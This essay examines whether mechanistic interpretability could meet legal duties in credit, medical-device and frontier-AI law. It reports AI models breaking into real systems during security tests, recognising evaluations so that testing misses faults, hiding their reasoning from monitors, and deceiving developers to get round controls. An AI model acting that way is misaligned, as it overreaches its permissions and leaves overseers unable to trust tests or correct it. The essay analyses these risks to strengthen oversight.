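In 2023, most evidence suggested that single neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

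Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown from one idea to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether the neuron has one function is partly a matter of definition. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on such definitions and on how much weak activity he includes, and he calls the argument a working hypothesis.

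Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons need no more units than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

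Even if each neuron is readable, the whole may not be. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for every token, a word or piece of a word. A person who spent ten seconds on each of those neurons would need

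$$286{,}000\times10\text{ seconds}\approx794\text{ hours}$$

to read the ones behind a single token. AI agents can do much of this reading, but then someone has to check the agents.

Features that consist of many neurons also raise doubts. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the network's activity, and assume that pushing further in that direction gives more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how hard he pushes. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Goodfire that concepts probably aren't packed together in neurons, but expects such packing in the channel that carries information between layers. All the measurements of neurons described here come from open models. Some of the findings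 probably carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, as testingthewaters (2026) suggests in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but outsiders can't check.

### How AI companies use these methods

Two of the largest research teams no longer have a complete account of a model as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

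Anthropic wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour both during training, before a model is released, and after deployment. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more, so inspecting the model's internal activity becomes more useful. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents, such as cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, to find out why the models acted as they did.

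These uses need only a reliable answer to a particular question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which don't require anyone to understand the model's mechanisms.

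### Four legal meanings of understanding

Even a complete and correct account of every circuit in a network would not satisfy most of the laws in question.

| What the law asks for | Would a complete circuit account be enough? | Would the legal document satisfy an interpretability researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| A documented and defended design | No, it doesn't show whether the data suit the use | No, it describes how people built the network, not what the network learned |
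| True reasons for one decision | Only if someone reduces it to a few plain factors | No, though she could test the reasons |
| A user's grasp of the limits | Not without test results and a readable summary | No, though it tells her which failures to investigate |
| Proof of performance | No, the law asks for tests in real conditions | No, it treats the network as a closed box |

**A documented design.** A linear regression shows why transparency isn't enough for conceptual soundness. Suppose a bank that makes car loans estimates what a repossessed car will sell for, as a percentage of its original price:

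$$\text{resale value}=90-10a-0.1m$$

where *a* is the car's age in years and *m* is its mileage in thousands of kilometres. A car that cost €40,000 and has covered 60,000 kilometres in three years should fetch 54% of its price, or €21,600. Anyone can read this formula, and there is nothing more to discover inside the model. But the bank built it on sales of petrol cars and now uses it for electric ones. If those keep only 40% of their price, the bank will get €16,000 and the estimate is €5,600 too high. A validator should reject the model for electric cars because the data don't represent them.

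An account of a neural network's circuits would have the same gap, but it could help the validator find patterns to question. For example, it could have shown whether the 1990s pneumonia network had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, though someone with medical knowledge would still have had to recognise why that pattern was dangerous.

The bank's design file would also not be enough for an interpretability researcher to understand how the model works. It might describe the training data, the number of layers and the reasons for choosing them, but two networks that fit the same description can learn to make their predictions in different ways.

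**Reasons for one decision.** The EU's Court of Justice has held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, so a trace through thousands of neurons wouldn't be sufficient either. Someone would have to reduce the trace to a few reasons, and complete knowledge of the network doesn't determine which reasons to choose, as the earlier example of the applicant with two flaws shows.

An explanation may also fail to help the person who receives it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analyses 168 legal cases and argues that people need access to evidence as well as explanations. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify it or test alternatives. The Houston teachers had this problem, and a diagram of a circuit would not have solved it unless they could also rerun the calculation on their own data.

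A researcher would find a credit notice far too brief, because "high utilisation" doesn't explain how the network used that input. But the lender's check, in which it changes the utilisation figure and reruns the model, is the same kind of experiment as activation patching, except that activation patching changes an internal component instead of an input. Intervening on internal components could sometimes reveal more. If a network infers applicants' race from a combination of other inputs, no single input would reveal this, but a researcher might find an internal feature that tracks race and test whether decisions change when she suppresses it. A change could be useful evidence that the model relies on a proxy, although Hewitt's result is a reason to test several strengths of the intervention before trusting it.

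**A user's understanding of limits.** The recruiter in the CV-screening example needs to know that the network finds only 40% of suitable applicants with career breaks. An expert could work this out from a full circuit account and a large set of applications, but testing the network is much easier. The apartment-price experiments suggest that giving the recruiter the circuit account might even do harm. The 40% figure is a good starting point for a researcher, who could compare the network's activity on similar CVs with and without a career break and look for the component that lowers the score.

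The retinal screening software IDx-DR did worse in clinics than on laboratory images, partly because novices took the photographs. An account of the network's internals would not show who takes the photographs, so the FDA would still need a trial to establish how well the software performs in clinics. The FDA could also authorise a network on strong trial results without an account of how it recognises disease.

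A researcher would reply that a test covers only the behaviour it triggers, and one of Shone and Dunlap's case studies supports this. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Performance tests alone would suggest that the methods work, because models do worse on questions about hacking after unlearning.

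### Circuits as compliance evidence

Several papers propose using mechanistic interpretability to meet legal duties. Golgoon and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that recognise possible violations of fair-lending law. They gave the model customer complaints, such as one from a single mother who was refused a higher credit limit, and asked whether each described a violation. On average, the model gave "yes" 2.26 times the probability of "no". But "yes" was the right answer to all eight questions, so a model that favoured "yes" regardless of the complaint would have done equally well.

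They then used activation patching on prompts about a man and a woman with different loan offers, and identified several attention heads as important. On the four prompts where the right answer was "yes", the model was between 1% and 18% more likely to answer "yes" than "no". The experiment shows how a compliance team might set up such a test, but the circuit is weak evidence because the model can barely perform the task.

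Tatsat and Shater, analysts at Barclays, make a broader case for using these methods in model validation, and try them on credit risk, bias and false statements by language models. They concede that the financial industry has not widely adopted the methods. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes using causal evidence about a model's circuits as a basis for private audits, certification and insurance. Schemes closer to current practice use simpler tools. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) would check transparency with feature attributions, simplified copies of the model and data documentation.

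The most direct test of circuits as legal evidence gave a poor result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would write the same thing in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. He used GPT-2 Small and the task with Mary and John. Finding a circuit involves choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each usable circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

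The most common statement, from 41.1% of the usable analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the different statements, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is about

$$1-(p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots)\approx73\%$$

Requiring everyone to use the same scoring method lowered this to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the analyses still disagreed 27% of the time. He proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. His loosest standard is 80%, almost twice the support for the most common statement.

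The study covers one small, old model and one task, and Mahale has yet to run a planned replication on a second model. The circuits also weren't arbitrary, since random circuits of the same size disagreed more often. One could object that the AI Act requires an account of a system's "general logic", not of which layers perform a task. Analyses using different methods might agree more often on a statement that the model identifies the repeated name and answers with the other one. But Mahale also tested statements written for affected people, which focus on the part of the input that mattered. The simplest of these had only two possible versions, and pairs of analyses still disagreed 39.5% of the time.

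Credit law allows some disagreement of this kind, since the CFPB's two official methods can give an applicant different principal reasons. But the CFPB chose and published those methods, while interpretability has no accepted standards for a regulator to adopt. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed both were partly right. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for shared guidelines, such as testing an explanation on randomly chosen cases and running the method on a scrambled network to check that it finds nothing.

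Proving that a network lacks a dangerous mechanism is even harder. A researcher can show that a circuit exists by finding it and intervening on it, but to show that none exists, she needs to account for everything the network might do, including what her method leaves unexplained. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls this problem largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

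*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software, will depend more on records than on explanations of the model's internal workings. If an agent wrongly closed a customer's account, the bank could use its records to reconstruct what information the agent received, which tools it used and who approved the closure. The records would show where a person or an automatic check could have stopped the mistake, even if nobody could explain why the model made it.

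## What the precedents show for frontier AI

None of the main rules written for frontier developers clearly requires them to explain how a trained model works internally. Lawmakers have asked for risk plans, test results and incident reports instead.

### What the frontier rules ask for

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, and Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain. The annex repeats the high-risk list's phrase about the relevance of parameters but adds "as applicable", so a developer can probably read it as narrowly as the CV vendor could.

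Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, describes one way to do this. A signatory sets measurable levels of capability for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and releases a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable with a safety margin. It sends the EU's AI Office a report with its evaluation results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also justify the release in detail and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

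Signatories to the Code must describe the model's architecture, or how its components are arranged, but they don't have to describe what the network learned to compute. The Code lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability" as a possible source of risk but sets no standard for explainability.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

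One part of the California law does concern what happens inside a model. In AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to report the incident and needs to give only a short, plain description. But a developer that can't tell deception from an ordinary mistake may not realise it has anything to report.

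New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The final version omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The New York law also makes the use of a model depend on a document. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the listed contents include nothing about the model. The state's financial regulator can require further information and has broad power to write rules,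 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might be able to ask for technical evidence later.

The US federal government has concentrated on models' hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention explaining the model, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that developers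 can do little to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

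The companies' own safety policies are structured like the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that each policy it studied set capability thresholds, committed the developer to test for them, and prescribed stronger security and limits on deployment as a model approached them. This approach is closer to the performance evidence used for medical devices than to a bank's review of conceptual soundness. However, frontier developers mostly choose their own tests, set their own passing scores and judge the results themselves.

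### Whether frontier models share what made earlier rules work

The FDA authorised the retinal screening software IDx-DR for one disease and one model of camera. California requires a frontier developer to state its model's intended uses, but the developer can list writing, coding and general assistance. The Federal Reserve and the other bank agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and suggest considering further analysis first. Almost every new customer of a general-purpose model uses it for something new. A deployer can set much narrower bounds. For example, a bank that uses a language model only to summarise complaints can test it on complaints.

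Lenders eventually see who defaults, and exchanges report trades almost at once. Some of a frontier model's mistakes are just as visible, such as code that doesn't run, but the harms that worry lawmakers most are less visible. California and New York define catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a regulator can't wait for enough such incidents to calculate a rate. Developers instead measure capabilities, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

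Tests without any failures leave a lot of room for rare ones. If a model passes *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The model could pass 10,000 tests in a row and still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it 10 million similar tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times daily. That may be tolerable if each failure is a bad summary, but not if each one helps someone make a weapon.

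The size of the harm is also harder to limit. A trading firm can calculate an order's exposure in advance, but nobody has a similar formula for an AI agent with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A repository can delete such a package, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

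Developers can stop models that run on their own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Knight Capital lost $460 million, and at the same average rate it would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, and Knight's staff took far longer than that to act. Once a developer lets people download a model's weights, it has no equivalent of the trading firm's kill switch.

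Bank validators need expertise, independence and enough influence to force changes. Frontier developers can find qualified outside evaluators, and the Code requires signatories to use them in most cases. It suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, as appropriate, access to the model's internal activity. These evaluators have less influence than bank validators. They can't block a model's release, though the signatory must report whether and how their findings affected its decision to release it. A signatory that searches early but can't find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

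Their job is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

### Models that can recognise a test

A credit model gives the same score to the same application in a test and in real use. Slack and colleagues had to build a detector to make a model behave differently during tests, but frontier models can often recognise tests without being designed to.

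In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. A model that recognises a test could behave better in it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

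Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks of a certain kind. It recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see a failure rate of

$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,p_{\text{real}}$$

If the model never recognises a test, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance falls to 26%. Only the tests it fails to recognise can reveal the fault, so running more doesn't help if it recognises them all.

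The Claude incidents involved the opposite mistake. Researchers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents show that a model's belief about whether a situation is real can be wrong and can affect what it does. They aren't examples of a model behaving well only because someone was watching, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

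The most serious difference from the earlier regimes is that a frontier model may behave differently in a trial than in later use. The FDA could rely on the IDx-DR trial because the software had no way of treating trial participants differently from later patients. Regulators who rely on trials of a frontier model need some evidence that it would behave the same way outside those trials.

### A clause patterned on conceptual soundness

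Three invented clauses can show how far each approach would carry over. The first adapts the bank review:

> A developer may release a model for a stated range of uses only after an independent reviewer has examined why the model's training should make it behave as intended in those uses, what evidence would show otherwise, and how thoroughly the developer looked for that evidence.

A developer could submit much of this today. It could describe the training data and methods, state the principles it wants the model to follow, and add the justification for release that the Code already requires. It could also include experiments on the model's internals. The system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. A reviewer could use such a result to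 judge how far to trust the ordinary tests.

The reviewer could come from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or from an outside evaluator with access to the weights. An internal risk team could do a first review if it didn't report to the people who wanted to launch the model. The reviewer would need the power to limit the model's uses, but not a complete account of the network, which nobody can supply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that an international body of supervisors has made a suggestion for insurers that would also fit frontier AI, which is that a system that can't provide enough confidence under new conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

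The clause would become a formality if the reviewer relied on the developer's own file, as JPMorgan's reviewers largely did. Evidence about the model's internals would also give developers a new way to mislead reviewers. Mahale found that defensible analyses of the same network can disagree, so a developer could run many and submit the most reassuring one. The reviewer should therefore choose some of the experiments herself and run them on the version the developer plans to release.

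### A clause patterned on denial reasons

A refused borrower receives reasons because the decision affected her. The closest equivalent for a frontier model is an explanation after it has caused serious harm:

> Within 30 days of a serious incident, the developer must tell the authority and the people harmed which principal factors led the model to act as it did. It may name a factor only if the action becomes much less frequent when the developer changes that factor and reruns the case.

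The Code already requires part of this. After an incident, signatories must send the authorities a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. An initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the analysis can follow later. Signatories don't have to give the analysis to the people harmed or test each factor by rerunning the model.

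A developer could run such a test today if it had kept the model version, the instructions and a record of the agent's actions. A language model's behavior can vary from run to run, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after reading an instruction that calls the system a simulation. If it deletes the files in 60 of 200 reruns with the instruction and 6 of 200 without it, the developer has good evidence that the instruction mattered. If the counts were 60 and 57, the developer should look for another cause.

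The model's own account of its reasoning wouldn't be enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

The authority could check the developer's explanation by repeating the reruns, but most of the people harmed couldn't, just as a refused applicant can't rerun a lender's model. The clause could also become paperwork, as Earnest's letters allegedly did, if staff picked "user error" or "misconfiguration" from a menu. And because it wouldn't prevent the first incident, it can't be the main protection against irreversible harm.

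Developers could comply with this clause more fully now than with the other two. It requires them to identify a few causes of an action that hold up when tested, but not to explain how the network turned those causes into the action, which is much harder.

### A clause patterned on device authorisation

The last clause replaces understanding with a trial:

> A developer may offer a model for a stated use only if the release version meets preset thresholds in tests that an independent body runs with material the developer has not seen. A later change needs a new test unless the authority has approved the method for testing it.

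The developer of a narrow product could submit good evidence now. A company selling an agent that checks invoices could have an independent body test it on 5,000 unseen invoices and publish the agent's error rate. Tests of a general model would have to cover dangerous abilities and the safeguards against misuse. An evaluator could measure how often hired attackers get past those safeguards with a fixed amount of time and money. A pass would apply only to attackers with similar resources.

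Government institutes and specialist evaluators could run these tests. The US government's classified cyber tests are a partial precedent, since the developer doesn't control them. However, the June order uses them to decide which models are covered, and it sets no safety threshold that a model must pass.

The Code also has an equivalent of the FDA's predicate devices. A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The reference model must generally have been through the full risk assessment, which should prevent long chains of weakly tested predicates. However, models already on the market when the Code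 appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment.

Such a trial could become a formality if developers trained their models to pass it, or if the tests covered only what was easy to score. Frequent updates add pressure to approve new versions on old evidence. Even an honestly run trial would reveal little about a model that recognised most of the tests.

### Positions on requiring interpretability

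Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for understanding models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that humanity's ignorance of how such powerful systems work was unacceptable, and that interpretability research was in a race with their growing abilities. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal deception or a drive for power in a model, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he described an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

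Amodei also cited mortgage decisions as a case where the law blocks opaque models by requiring explanations. The CFPB's examinations of car lenders suggest that the law is a weaker barrier than he thought.

Despite the urgency, he opposed requiring companies to use interpretability at that stage, because the methods were so new that a legislator wouldn't know what to ask for. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before release. That was sensible in 2025, and the lack of accepted standards still supports it. But a disclosure rule alone lets a company comply by reporting that it did very little. California's law has this weakness, although a company that publishes a plan must follow it.

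Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that interpretability methods will become reliable enough to depend on so heavily. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and that failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that none exists. He was also pessimistic about judging a model only by its behaviour, since a model skilled at deception could behave well under examination. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

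Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable the tools can become, but a regulator can act without settling the question. If Nanda is right, a law shouldn't accept a clean internal scan as proof of safety, but it could require a developer to investigate a worrying result. The bank regulators were similarly cautious in 2011 about being reassured by a close match with a benchmark.

Advocates of approval rules want developers to prove safety before release, by whatever method. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed FDA-style oversight for foundation models, a class that includes frontier models. The strongest reason for this approach is that some harms can't be undone, so penalties afterward come too late. Approval rules also give companies a reason to pay for better tests. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned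 that FDA-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if regulators copied it too simply. They argued that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies can be involved in building and using one system. They thought better testing and experience with other AI rules could reduce some of these problems.

An approval rule also needs a test that the regulator can trust. If the regulator approves a model after weak tests, customers may be more confident in the model than the evidence justifies. Refusing every model until perfect tests exist would amount to a ban on new frontier models. Some people would support such a ban, but it needs its own justification.

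Others would judge companies by results. Alex John London's case for relying on careful tests of medical AI also applies well to narrow products. It is weaker for a frontier model that can recognise when it is being tested, and evidence about the model's internals may be most useful in that case. An experiment like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 can show that a model's test results are too optimistic without explaining the whole model.

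Liability has the advantage that lawmakers don't need to decide in advance which tests or explanations are good enough. Its main problem is that a company can't pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company could pay at most $500 billion. Then

$$\text{expected damage}=\$10\text{ billion}\qquad\text{expected payment}=\$0.5\text{ billion}$$

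so the company has far too little financial reason to prevent it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases in which the harm could easily have been much worse. If the same practice would cause ten such accidents on average, courts could cover the missing $9.5 billion by adding $950 million to each award. He also proposed strict liability, under which victims needn't prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance.

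This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss. New York's law doesn't help them much, because it gives individuals no right to sue for violations and leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. A duty to keep the model version and records of its actions would make such claims easier to prove, because an expert could rerun the case even if nobody understood the network.
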